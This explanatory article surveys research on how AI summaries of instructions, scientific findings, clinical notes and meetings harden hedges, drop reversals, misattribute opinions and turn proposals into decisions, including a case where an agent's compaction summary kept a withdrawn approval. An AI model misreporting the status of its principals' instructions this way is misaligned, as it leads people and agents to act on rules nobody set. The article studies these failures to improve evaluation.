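# Faithfulness of AI Summaries of Changing Rules and Instructions

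## What a summary of changing instructions has to preserve

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, summarize a lot of text for people who will not reread the original. Some of that text is instructions, such as what a company's staff may refund, which files an assistant must leave alone, or what a tenant owes. An AI system's principal is the person or body whose instructions it should follow. Principals think aloud, make exceptions, pass on a colleague's opinion and change their minds, so their instructions are rarely final. Someone who acts on a summary of those instructions should do what they would have done after reading the whole record.

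Researchers usually judge a summary by its faithfulness, the degree to which it contains only what its source supports and keeps the same meaning. Faithfulness differs from truth. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) point out in *SummaC* that a summary that adds correct background facts not found in the document is accurate but inconsistent with it.

Summaries of changing instructions arise in several kinds of work. Meeting software turns a discussion into minutes and a list of decisions. Assistants with agent memory save notes from conversations and retrieve them in later sessions. An AI agent carrying out a long task with software tools eventually runs out of room for its history. Context compaction replaces that history with a shorter summary so the agent can continue. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, notes that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex do this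 automatically, often without anyone reading the result. Lawyers and officials rely on digests of statutes and contracts. Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022), in *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language*, want systems that give each party to a contract an "at a glance" summary of its rights and duties.

### Nine messages about refunds

Suppose a support manager sends an assistant these messages in the course of a month:

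1. Refunds up to $100 need no approval.
2. I'm leaning towards $200, let me think.
3. Never refund gift cards.
4. Gift cards are fine for this week's outage.
5. Scrap the $200 idea.
6. Probably best to copy finance on anything big.
7. Sara thinks we should require receipts.
8. Require receipts above $50.
9. Forget receipts until the audit is over.

At the end of the month, the outage week is over but the audit is still running. The assistant needs a rule record, which lists every rule with its current status, force, conditions, source and date. The correct record follows, with message numbers in place of dates.

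| Rule | Status at month's end | Force | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds need no approval | In force | No obligation to ask | Up to $100 | Message 1 |
| Do not refund gift cards | In force | Prohibition | None; the exception for the outage week has expired | Message 3; exception in message 4 |
| Copy finance | Stands as advice | Tentative recommendation | "Big" refunds, with no amount given | Message 6 |
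| Ask for receipts | Suspended until the audit ends | Obligation, when it applies | Above $50 | Message 8; suspension in message 9 |

The $200 figure has no row because the manager never adopted it. Message 1 implies that refunds above $100 need approval, but the manager never wrote that, so the record should mark it as an inference. The manager would also need to decide whether the exception covers a customer affected by the outage who asks for a gift-card refund a week late.

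A fluent but bad summary of the same messages might read, "The refund limit is $200. Gift cards are refundable. Copy finance on large refunds. Receipts are required above $50." It covers all four subjects and sounds like a policy.

The $200 sentence contains two errors. One is hardening, which means presenting a tentative, reported or conditional statement as a settled fact or rule: the manager was only leaning towards $200. The other is a dropped reversal. A reversal is a later statement that withdraws, suspends or replaces an earlier one, and a summary drops it by giving the earlier statement as current and omitting the later one that cancelled it. Here the manager scrapped the idea in message 5. (The word "limit" also shifts the meaning a little, since the manager set a threshold for approval and no ceiling on refunds.)

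"Gift cards are refundable" presents an expired exception as the general rule and omits the ban. The finance sentence turns advice into an order, which is a comparatively mild error but easy to overlook. The receipts sentence also leaves out a reversal, and its wording is almost the same as message 8.

### The properties at stake

The bad summary gets the subjects right but loses the stance, attribution, conditions, duration and current status, as well as whether something is required, allowed or forbidden. Most of these depend on a few small words in the source.

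Stance is how firmly a speaker commits to a statement, and whether it is the speaker's own or a report of someone else's view. Speakers lower their commitment with hedges such as "probably" or "I'm leaning towards", which mark a statement as uncertain or provisional. Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025), in *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, labelled almost 5,000 sentences from Israel's parliament for features of this kind. They distinguish epistemic stance, which expresses knowledge or an estimate ("I'm certain"), from effective stance, which expresses an attitude towards what the speaker is talking about ("must", "hoped"). The distinction matters for instructions because a hedged claim about the world may turn out to be true however a summary words it, but when the manager leans towards $200, there is no fact to discover until someone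 makes the decision.

Most measurements of hardening nevertheless come from factual text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, compare the certainty that a passage expresses before and after a model rewrites it. If c is expressed certainty on a scale from 0 to 1, the change is

δ = c(rewritten text) − c(source text),

and a positive δ is certainty inflation, the measured form of hardening: the output expresses more certainty than the source. The step from "leaning towards $200" to "the limit is $200" would give a large positive δ. The receipts sentence would give roughly zero when set against message 8, because the manager's wording there was already firm. Measures of certainty can therefore detect hardening and still miss a dropped reversal entirely.

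Attribution is the part of stance that concerns whose view a statement expresses. Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, illustrate it with the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The writer vouches that Trurit said this but takes no position on whether it is true; only Trurit does. *Examining Political Rhetoric with Epistemic Stance Detection* (2022) records such cases as triples of source, event and label, with an "uncommitted" label for a writer who only passes on a view. In message 7, the manager likewise vouches that Sara holds her opinion but takes no position on receipts until message 8.

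Murzaku and Rambow tested seven language models on sentences from news reports. On the writer's own beliefs, the best score was 78.9 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of correct labels a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct. On beliefs that the writer attributed to someone else, the best score was 25.3. The best system's most common errors were about whose belief it was, and it often attributed the other person's view to the writer. The models date from early 2025 and the scoring required exact matches, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The direction of the error is still worrying, because it would turn Sara's opinion into the manager's rule.

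Deontic force is whether a rule obliges, permits or forbids. Sancheti and colleagues used six categories for lease contracts: obligation, entitlement, prohibition, permission, no obligation and no entitlement. Message 1 belongs under "no obligation" because it frees the assistant from having to ask. The verb alone does not settle the category, since "shall", which made up 44.6% of the expressions the study's annotators marked, was used for obligations, for entitlements and sometimes for the absence of either. For this reason, the US government's *Plain Language Guide Series* advises officials to drop "shall" and write "must" for an obligation, "must not" for a prohibition, "may" for discretion and "should" for a recommendation. The manager's remark about finance is a recommendation, which none of the six contract categories covers, and a summary that drops the words "Probably best to" turns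 it into an order.

A summary has to preserve a rule's duration as well as the conditions and scope that determine which cases it covers, such as refunds above $50. In *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues distinguish obligations that persist until something ends them from obligations that hold only while a condition holds. For example, a driver who causes a crash owes damages until they are paid, but the duty to speak quietly in church lasts only as long as the visit. The gift-card ban is persistent, and so are standing constraints, which are instructions about how to do work that stay in force until changed, such as "don't delete anything until I confirm". The gift-card exception held only for the outage week, so a summary that includes it without "this week's" turns a temporary permission into a persistent one.

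Current status is the hardest property to determine from any single message. *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022), which discusses legal systems in which one act amends another, distinguishes a rule's validity (it belongs to the system) from its efficacy (it applies in a given period). A rule can be valid but inapplicable, as the receipts rule is during the audit. A summariser who deleted that rule would also be wrong because, unlike the $200 idea, it comes back when the audit ends.

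The latest message on a topic isn't always the current rule either. The latest message about gift cards allows refunds, but it has expired. During the outage week, an assistant could rightly have refunded a gift card for a customer affected by the outage. The same nine messages produce different records on different days, so every record needs to state the date on which it holds.

### Omission and distortion

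A summary can omit information or distort it by changing its meaning. Evaluators tend to score the two separately. *TOFUEVAL* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) rates how complete a dialogue summary is separately from whether its sentences are consistent with the dialogue. Under the annotators' guideline in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a sentence counts as consistent even if it omits some or all of the specific details in the source. Another common measure is retention, the share of source items still present in a summary, whether or not they are stated correctly. If the items are the four subjects in the manager's messages, the bad summary retains all of them.

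Separate scores make sense for most text, because every summary has to leave things out. They work badly for changing instructions, because leaving out one message can make a sentence about another false. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that, in fact-checking, missing context is a problem only if including it would change the verdict on a claim from true to false, or the reverse. This test also works well for summaries of changing instructions. By this test, a summary can omit Sara's opinion, because the manager issued a rule on receipts immediately afterwards. But it has to include the suspension in message 9, which makes "receipts are required above $50" false.

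A dropped reversal is therefore an omission that causes a distortion, and a scoring scheme that counts it only as a completeness error will understate it. Some schemes have a category close to it. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) uses "decontextualization" for hypothetical scenarios presented as facts and statements stripped of important qualifications. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) calls content misleading when it is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported. The receipts sentence is arguably worse, because it is correct only as a report of what the manager once wrote, and the assistant will read it as a current rule.

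### Why a supporting passage is not enough

The usual test of faithfulness checks whether the source supports each sentence of a summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, describe this rule as conjunctive, meaning that a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. They also found that people apply it loosely. On two of four standard benchmarks, human verdicts followed the average quality of a summary's sentences more closely than the quality of its worst sentence. This held for all five models used to judge the sentences.

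A strict reader could still use the test to reject "the limit is $200" in the refund summary. No message supports that claim, and the error types that Tang and colleagues list include opinions stated as fact and mismatches of tense or modality. But even a strict reader could not use the test to reject the sentence about receipts, because message 8 fully supports it.

The method of Laban and colleagues shows mechanically how the reversal disappears. Software splits the document and the summary into sentences, and a model estimates, for every pair, the probability that the document sentence entails the summary sentence. In the basic version each summary sentence keeps only its highest score, and the summary's score is the average of these:

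score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

Here Eᵢⱼ is the probability that document sentence i entails summary sentence j, and N is the number of summary sentences. For the receipts sentence, the maximum comes from message 8, so deleting message 9 or repeating it ten times would not change the score. A second version uses the full distribution of entailment scores instead of the maximum, but message 9 only adds another low score, much as the messages about gift cards do.

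Instructions for human judges can have the same gap. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2023), annotators accept a sentence if at least one source article supports it, which is reasonable for a summary of news reports that differ. A thesis on hospital records, *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024), requires that some subset of the source notes entail the summary. It explicitly sets aside inconsistencies among the notes, but inconsistencies among the manager's messages are where the rules changed.

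Looking for contradicting passages as well is an obvious fix, but it would also flag correct summaries wherever a principal has reversed a rule, because some passage will contradict the right answer. The annotation scheme in *Where did you get that?* (2025) lets a judge mark a source sentence as refuting a statement, even one that it partly supports. Such a check would flag the receipts sentence, but it would also flag the correct record, because message 4 contradicts the ban on gift cards and message 8 contradicts "no receipts for now". To choose between the passages, a judge has to know what order they came in and how long each instruction applies.

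Checkers that verify one claim at a time are bad at detecting changes in order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books, split each into events, and had a model retell the events in a different order. Each event stayed true to the source, but the story changed. They measured how often a checker scored a correct summary above a reordered one, where guessing gives 50%. Four methods that verify sentences or single facts all stayed below 57%, and the best model reading the whole text reached about 64%. The test used stories rather than rules, and newer models may do better on whole texts. But a method that examines claims independently cannot detect their order, which matters in the receipts case because receipts would be compulsory if the manager had sent message 9 before message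 8.

Splitting text into separate claims can also remove the words that show how long an instruction lasts. *VeriFact* (2025) reports a hand analysis of 451 facts that a standard tool had extracted from model answers. Some facts were missing a condition, and elsewhere the tool had missed a relation of time or dependence between sentences. If a manager says "Forget receipts until the audit is over" and the extracted claim is only "Forget receipts", a temporary pause in the rule looks permanent.

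A sounder test compares the summary with the rules in force at a given moment. Each of Chu's simulated tasks has a permission ledger, which lists the actions an agent may take, those it may not, and those that need confirmation from a named approver. Each task also has a log of later approvals and withdrawals. Chu judges a summary against the state of both at the moment of compaction. In one task, a simulated approver, Ben Mehta, approved a renaming at step 1 and withdrew the approval at step 3. The agent wrote in its summary that Mehta had approved the renaming, with a condition attached. A search for a supporting passage would find step 1, but the ledger and log together show that the agent no longer had approval.

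## How tentative wording becomes firm when a model rewrites it

A model can make a tentative claim firm even when it is only paraphrasing a single sentence. One scientific paper suggested that the happiness of having a child "may be strongest" the first time. When asked to paraphrase that sentence, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote that the happiness "is strongest" the first time. Someone who read only the paraphrase would have no reason to suspect that the original was less certain.

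The example comes from Belem and colleagues, who measured how often this happens with simple prompts, chosen to match what everyday users type. They gave five models 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them from a pool that a classifier had labelled uncertain. Each model paraphrased every sentence. It also rewrote the scientific findings as if for *The New York Times* and the X-ray sentences for a patient with no medical training.

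### How often certainty shifts

Certainty distortion (CD) is the share of rewrites in which δ, the change in expressed certainty, is not zero. It has an upward and a downward part:

CD = CD↑ + CD↓,

where CD↑ is the share of rewrites with δ > 0 (hardening) and CD↓ is the share with δ < 0 (softening). To estimate the sign of δ, a further model, GPT-5.4 mini, saw the two texts without labels and chose which one expressed the main finding with more certainty. Its five-point scale ran from "clearly" one text to "clearly" the other. It judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers treated contradictory verdicts as no change. Its verdicts tracked average human opinion better than a typical person's did.

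The table gives the distortion rates that Belem and colleagues found, in percent, with the models in order of their average.

| Task | GPT-5.4 nano | Qwen3 8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science: paraphrase | 37.5 | 43.1 | 48.1 | 60.2 | 64.0 |
| Science: news | 44.3 | 57.7 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 69.3 |
| X-ray: paraphrase | 25.8 | 31.1 | 29.1 | 24.3 | 38.3 |
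| X-ray: patient version | 12.5 | 18.2 | 20.1 | 26.8 | 26.0 |
| Average | 30.0 | 37.5 | 43.0 | 46.7 | 49.4 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B hardened both science and X-ray sentences 1.5 to 2.0 times as often as they softened them. GPT-5.4 nano hardened and softened science sentences about equally often, but it hardened X-ray sentences three times as often as it softened them. Llama 3.3 70B hardened and softened science sentences equally often, and it softened X-ray sentences more often than it hardened them.

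Averages over all sentences understate the risk to hedged ones. In the least certain quarter of the scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the sentences. The same models lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the sentences in the most certain quarter. Some movement towards the middle is inevitable, because sentences at either extreme have little room to become more extreme. But the two quarters are the same size, so that effect alone would not make models raise certainty more often than they lower it.

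Most of the shifts were small. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs that the judge called "clearly" different, distortion in news rewriting fell from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%, depending on the model. Four of the five models still made the wording firmer more often than they made it more tentative. The higher rates therefore measure how often the wording changed, and are little guide to how often a reader would believe something different as a result.

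Larger models did somewhat better, though not consistently. On news rewriting, distortion fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for the much larger Claude Opus 4.7. The full-size GPT-5.4 distorted 46.1% of the findings, slightly more than its smallest version did, but it hardened only 15.1%, so it must have softened about 31%, twice as many. On X-ray paraphrases, the same model mostly hardened the wording. Hardening is common but has exceptions, and how a model rewrites one kind of text is a weak guide to how it rewrites another.

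In a smaller experiment that was closer to ordinary summarizing, the five models paraphrased 500 whole abstracts and summarized their main findings. The judge compared only claims it could match between source and output. Certainty shifted in 15% to 25% of these claims, a lower rate than for single sentences, but claims became firmer 3 to 11 times as often as they became more tentative. Belem and colleagues had not checked this version of the judge against human judgments, and they call the results initial evidence.

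### Five paraphrases in a row

Text is often rewritten more than once. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own previous output, up to five times, and compared every version with the original sentence.

Hardening of the X-ray sentences increased with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Softening stayed roughly flat for all the models, so almost all the added distortion was toward greater certainty. In one chain, each step looks like a fair paraphrase of the one before it, but the wording went from "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) to saying that the effusions "may be present" and finally that they "are present".

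For the scientific findings, by contrast, nearly all of the distortion appeared at the first paraphrase, and the rates then levelled off. Belem and colleagues suggest that the density of hedges explains part of the difference. The X-ray sentences contained 4.84 uncertainty markers per 100 words and the scientific findings 1.54, so an X-ray sentence often had another hedge left to weaken after the first rewrite. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the gap in density exists partly because the researchers deliberately included many uncertain X-ray sentences.

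The chains also show why hardening is difficult to undo. From the second round on, the model was given only its own previous version, so once "could be" had become "are", the text no longer showed that the original was tentative. In the X-ray chains, sentences that had become firmer than the original rarely went back.

### Hedged diagnoses in clinical notes

*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested longer documents, where a model also has to decide what to leave out. Its benchmark has 1,200 texts drawn from discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. A rule-based program identified 9,184 findings in them, each paired with the words that set its certainty, such as "possible" before "pneumonia". The program sorted these pairs into five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, indeterminate, and under investigation. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b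 then wrote a handoff summary of each document for another clinician and a plain-language version for the patient.

Under the basic prompt, which did not mention uncertainty, only 33% to 55% of the findings appeared in the output. Of those, 34% to 46% kept their original level of certainty, 38% to 45% lost their hedging and became flat assertions, and 4% to 6% became more certain but were still hedged. Only 1% to 2% became more hedged than the source. At least 95% of the distortion that the benchmark classifies therefore made findings sound more certain.

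Multiplying the rates for each model and task shows that between 11% and 24% of the marked findings reached the reader with the right level of certainty. These figures overstate the problem, because a summary may omit a finding for good reason. Tentative findings restated as definite are a greater worry, because a doctor may order another scan for a "possible" pneumonia but start treatment for a definite one.

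The exact figures call for some caution, partly because the published rates combine hedges with plain negations such as "no pneumonia". These negations make up about a third of the marked findings, and dropping the cue from one would turn an absent disease into a present one, which is a different and worse error than dropping a hedge. The rates also leave 8% to 16% of the surviving findings uncategorized. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds judged 82% of a sample of the extracted pairs correct. The program recognized a surviving finding by its wording or its entry in a medical vocabulary, so it may have missed some everyday synonyms in the patient versions.

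Belem and colleagues found a lower rate than Du and colleagues, with certainty shifting in only 2% to 5% of sentences when models paraphrased or simplified the findings section of X-ray reports. Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. Many sentences in an X-ray report are plain descriptions with no tentative wording to harden, whereas Du and colleagues counted only findings with a certainty cue attached. Handoff summaries also compress more than paraphrases do, and a rule-based scorer may flag changes that a model judge does not. Although their rates differ, both studies found that hardening is usually more common than softening.

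### Broader claims in science summaries

In an earlier study, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee measured a related problem. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for three signs that a summary made a broader claim than its source.

One sign that a summary has made a claim firmer can be a generic, which is a statement about a whole category that does not give a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective". Another is a change from past to present tense. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives the example of a treatment that "was effective in this study" becoming one that "is effective". The third is a recommendation where the source only described a result. One abstract presented its results as relevant to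 clinical practice, "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for heart patients. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary, the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach".

These markers mostly concern which people and times a claim covers, and only indirectly how firmly the writer commits to it. Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the broadened claims still contained hedges such as "suggests" or "may", so their rates don't measure how often summaries made claims sound more certain.

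Across all models, the odds of containing at least one marker were twice as high for a summary as for the original abstract. When simply asked to summarize 100 medical abstracts, Llama 3.3 70B introduced a broader claim that the source lacked in 71% of cases, ChatGPT-4o in 48%, DeepSeek in 29% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14%. The models made the opposite error, narrowing a broad claim, in 2% to 5% of cases. Claude models did well in this study, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the highest distortion rates in Belem and colleagues' study of news rewriting. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so neither result supports a general ranking of developers.

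Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts write short summaries of medical studies for clinicians. For 100 articles, the experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles themselves to contain a broad claim. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

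#### Is it an error or a difference of genre?

In the blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, the psychologist Grawitch accepts the study's measurements but disputes what they mean. Grawitch argues that abstracts in elite journals are deliberately the most guarded text scientists write, so any attempt at interpretation will look like an error by comparison. Readers expect a summary to make sense of the findings, and a paper's discussion section often generalizes much further than its abstract. The journal's experts are also a narrow standard because they write for clinicians. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on the study's own paper with two newer models, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the generalizations did not reliably appear, but Grawitch acknowledges that this tested only one document.

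The objection is right that Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether a broader claim was warranted, so their results cannot show how many summaries misled anyone about the science. They answer that a user who asks only for a summary has not asked for the scope to change. Grawitch also gives too little weight to the comparison with human experts, who were writing summaries too and stayed close to the articles.

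There is some evidence that readers notice the difference, though the effects are modest. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, as well as ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, to rate how broadly one-sentence research conclusions applied in generic, past-tense and hedged versions. On a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people", past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics and hedged versions 0.30 lower. Laypeople read the generic versions more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, by 0.3 to 0.5 points. Psychologists also marked past-tense versions down by about half a point more than laypeople did, so laypeople, who most need a summary, may be the least sensitive to its tense.

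Peters and colleagues then asked which wording would best report a typical significant result. Only 6% of the human participants chose the bare generic ("XYZ is an effective treatment"), while 64% preferred "This study suggests that". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time. DeepSeek's choices mostly matched those of the humans. ChatGPT-5's use of the generic is therefore hard to defend as simply what people want from a summary.

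### Why the wording becomes firmer

Stronger reporting verbs are the easiest cause to see. In one of the scientific sentences, studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can make a wound regenerate. In the news versions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed this to "Scientists have discovered", and Gemini and Qwen3 changed it to "Researchers have discovered". GPT-5.4 nano, which had the lowest distortion rate, kept "provide evidence that". Belem and colleagues noticed this pattern by reading examples and did not measure how much of the hardening came from verbs.

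Those verbs are typical of science journalism, and news conventions evidently contribute to the distortion. Asking for a news story instead of a paraphrase added 27 percentage points of distortion for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 15 for Gemini and Qwen3, but only 5 to 7 for Llama and GPT-5.4 nano. News conventions cannot be the whole cause, because plain paraphrases of the same findings already shifted certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases.

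Shortening a text may also make its claims firmer, since hedges take up words and the main claim usually survives without them. Belem and colleagues found that shorter outputs were more likely to be firmer than the source, but the effect of news rewriting remained after they controlled for length. Even among rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models made about half of the news versions firmer.

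*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) varied how notes expressed uncertainty while keeping the length limit fixed. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to fit eight notes into 25 words, it turned 28% of claims with a bracketed hedge into plain statements of fact, compared with 11% when a labelled field stated the same uncertainty. Lengthening the bracketed hedge did not make the model more likely to keep it.

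The clinical benchmark results are also evidence against brevity as the main cause. The handoff summaries were under stronger pressure to compress, yet they preserved certainty in 43% to 46% of surviving findings, compared with 34% to 39% for the patient versions. The X-ray sentences of Belem and colleagues are evidence against blaming the lay audience instead, because for four of the five models, the patient version distorted certainty less than a plain paraphrase did.

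Two further explanations, that models fail to understand hedges and that they strengthen claims they already believe, look weak. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how certain a marked finding was, it chose the correct level out of five 78% of the time, far more often than it preserved the level while rewriting. Belem and colleagues asked the models about each scientific claim and found no meaningful correlation between the models' answers and the direction of the shift.

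Training may matter more. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models pick up broad phrasing from their training texts, and that the people who rate answers during training prefer ones that sound confident and widely applicable. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work on question answering in which a preference for confident language appeared after training on human ratings. No one has yet tested this explanation on rewriting, where the source supplies the right level of certainty. Explicitly asking models to preserve that level reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, which suggests that the distortion is a habit.

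### How often human writers do the same

People also exaggerate when they summarize. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases that leading UK universities issued in 2011. Compared with the journal articles, 40% of the relevant releases gave more direct advice, 33% made stronger causal claims from correlational data, and 36% went further in applying animal or laboratory research to humans.

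When a press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories about it did too, compared with 18% when the release was accurate. A model paraphrasing its own last version is in much the same position as a journalist working from an exaggerated release.

The rate at which human writers overstate causal claims depends heavily on the definition and the year. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, stopped counting phrases such as "might cause" as overstatements, because readers do not consistently rank them as stronger than "linked to". They cite a reanalysis of the 2011 releases that used a similar definition and put the rate at 19% instead of 33%. In their own samples, the rate was 28% in early 2014 and 13% in early 2015, after the earlier study had attracted wide attention. They do not claim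 that the study caused the fall.

Belem and colleagues provide the fairest comparison between models and people. They ran the same judge on human-written news about the same 397 findings, and it detected a shift in certainty in 23.9% of the human versions, against 44% to 75% of the models' versions. The comparison is rough because the journalists had worked under different conditions and may have known more about each study, but it suggests that the models shift certainty more often than the news writing they imitate.

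### From findings to instructions

These studies all concern factual claims. None of them tested how models summarize a manager's messages, so their percentages are not estimates of how often "I'm leaning towards $200" becomes "the limit is $200".

The general tendency probably carries over to instructions. "Probably best to copy finance" is built much like "possible pneumonia", since both start with a hedge that can be removed and still leave a phrase that reads well. The results for the least certain sentences are also relevant, because tentative instructions are the ones a summary must not make firmer. If models have learned how news sounds, they may also have learned how policies sound. A request for "a summary of our refund policy" could then lead to firm wording, as a request for a news story did, although nobody appears to have tested this.

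Peters and Chin-Yee's three markers work poorly for summaries of rules. A correct summary of rules is normally general, in the present tense and meant to guide action, so "Never refund gift cards" would meet all three. Their most relevant marker, the shift from description to recommendation, was rare. With the plain prompt, four older models turned a description into a recommendation in 19 of 800 summaries and did the reverse in 30. This is some evidence that models don't often turn descriptions into orders. It doesn't measure how often advice becomes an order, because both count as guiding action.

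The advice measure of Sumner and colleagues is closer, since it ranks advice by how explicit and direct it is. But the link they found between exaggerated advice in press releases and in news did not replicate in a later sample. Bratton and colleagues think exaggerated advice is hard to define, because the right phrasing may change with the audience. The refund case mostly avoids this difficulty, because the manager's message and the summary are both for the assistant.

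A small shift in the certainty of a scientific claim usually does little harm, but for an instruction the important boundary is whether the manager has decided. Changing "I'm leaning towards $200" to "I'm planning on $200" would count as hardening, but a careful assistant would still wait. If the wording became "the limit is $200", the assistant would have no reason to wait. The stricter count of clear shifts, 4.3% to 15.6% in news rewriting, is therefore probably a better comparison than the headline rates. Even a rate in that range would be harmful for a standing rule, because the assistant would apply the error to every refund until someone noticed.

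## Summaries of conversations and meetings: proposals, opinions and decisions

In a conversation, people often propose a rule in one turn and accept or reject it in another. For example, "Could we pay small refunds as store credit?" is only a question until someone with the authority to decide answers it. A model could therefore preserve the certainty of every sentence and still report the wrong outcome.

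Tang and colleagues note that dialogue mixes questions, answers and opinions from several people, so a model has to work out how each remark relates to the others. *What's under the hood* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on meeting summaries, lists further difficulties. Speakers have different roles, which can change with the topic. For example, a finance officer may decide how refunds appear in the accounts but only advise on what customers receive. People also interrupt each other, repeat themselves and rely on earlier discussions without mentioning them.

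People can also agree by staying silent. If a manager says, "We'll do it unless anyone objects," and nobody speaks, the plan is agreed, but silence after a junior colleague's suggestion decides nothing. The two silences look identical in a transcript because neither leaves any text.

Meetings are also long. The 232 meetings in QMSum, a standard research collection, average 557 turns. Their human-written summaries are about 1/130 as long as the transcripts, which leaves little room for a remark like "let's come back to that", even when it determines the outcome.

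### How a deferred proposal becomes a decision

Suppose the support manager from the refund example meets with Sara and Omar, who works in finance. Sara asks, "Could we pay small refunds as store credit? I think it would save money." Omar asks whether customers would have to accept it, and nobody knows. The manager says, "I like it, but let's come back to it next month." Sara replies, "Okay, I'll draft something."

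An AI notetaker then writes these minutes: "The team agreed to pay small refunds as store credit, which will save money. Sara will draft the policy."

Almost every phrase in the minutes has some basis in the conversation. The manager said "I like it" but then put off the decision, and Sara's "Okay" accepted the delay, though both phrases sound like agreement. "The team agreed" also omits that only the manager could decide. The minutes present Sara's opinion about saving money as a prediction without attributing it to her, and they change her "something" to "the policy", as if there were already a policy to write down. They leave out Omar's question, although the answer might rule the idea out.

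Accurate minutes would be only a little longer: "Sara proposed paying small refunds as store credit and thinks it would save money. Omar asked whether customers would have to accept it; nobody knew. The manager likes the idea but deferred the decision to next month. Sara will prepare a draft. Refunds continue as before."

The conventions of minutes may encourage models to report undecided ideas as settled. *You need to MIMIC to get FAME* (2025), which creates artificial meetings for research, includes a prompt for writing summaries in the style of QMSum. The prompt includes the instruction "Frame points as decisions or facts" and the example phrase "It was agreed...". It also allows for proposals, since another example is "The team proposed...". Still, a model that follows the instruction literally has to present a deferred idea as a decision or a fact, although it is neither.

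*Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) has a more careful prompt, which sorts points into decisions, actions, insights and context. It defines a decision as a final choice or an agreement reached, so the store credit idea would not qualify. The prompt has no label for an open proposal, so the idea would probably end up among the "insights", which include discussion points. The prompt also asks for a certainty score, but this measures the model's confidence in its own assessment. A remark can therefore be rated as important with 95% certainty even when the speaker was only half committed to it.

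Errors in minutes matter partly because people who missed the meeting act on the minutes. Bussewitz (2026), in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*, reports that the tools can deliver a recap and a to-do list for every participant seconds after an hour-long video meeting. Automatic minutes may also become evidence in court, where "the team agreed" could count as proof of a decision that nobody made. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a criminal defendant to give prosecutors documents he had written for his lawyers, because he had already shared them with Anthropic's Claude. That case did not involve meeting notes, but a lawyer whom Bussewitz interviewed fears that notetakers could make clients lose the confidentiality of their legal conversations in a similar way.

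### Error categories and how often they occur

Researchers have sorted errors in dialogue summaries into types since at least 2021, and several of those types fit the errors in the invented minutes.

Changing "could we pay" to "agreed to pay" is close to what *CONFIT* (Tang, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls a modality error, a mistake with words such as "may", "should" or "could". In the paper's example, "School may be cancelled today" becomes "School is cancelled today." *CONFIT* also counts negation errors, where a summary adds or drops a "not".

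*Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines negation errors more broadly, in a way that fits meetings better. The definition includes wrong conclusions drawn from events that the speakers contradicted or never confirmed. The store credit minutes would qualify, even though no "not" is missing, because the manager never confirmed the proposal.

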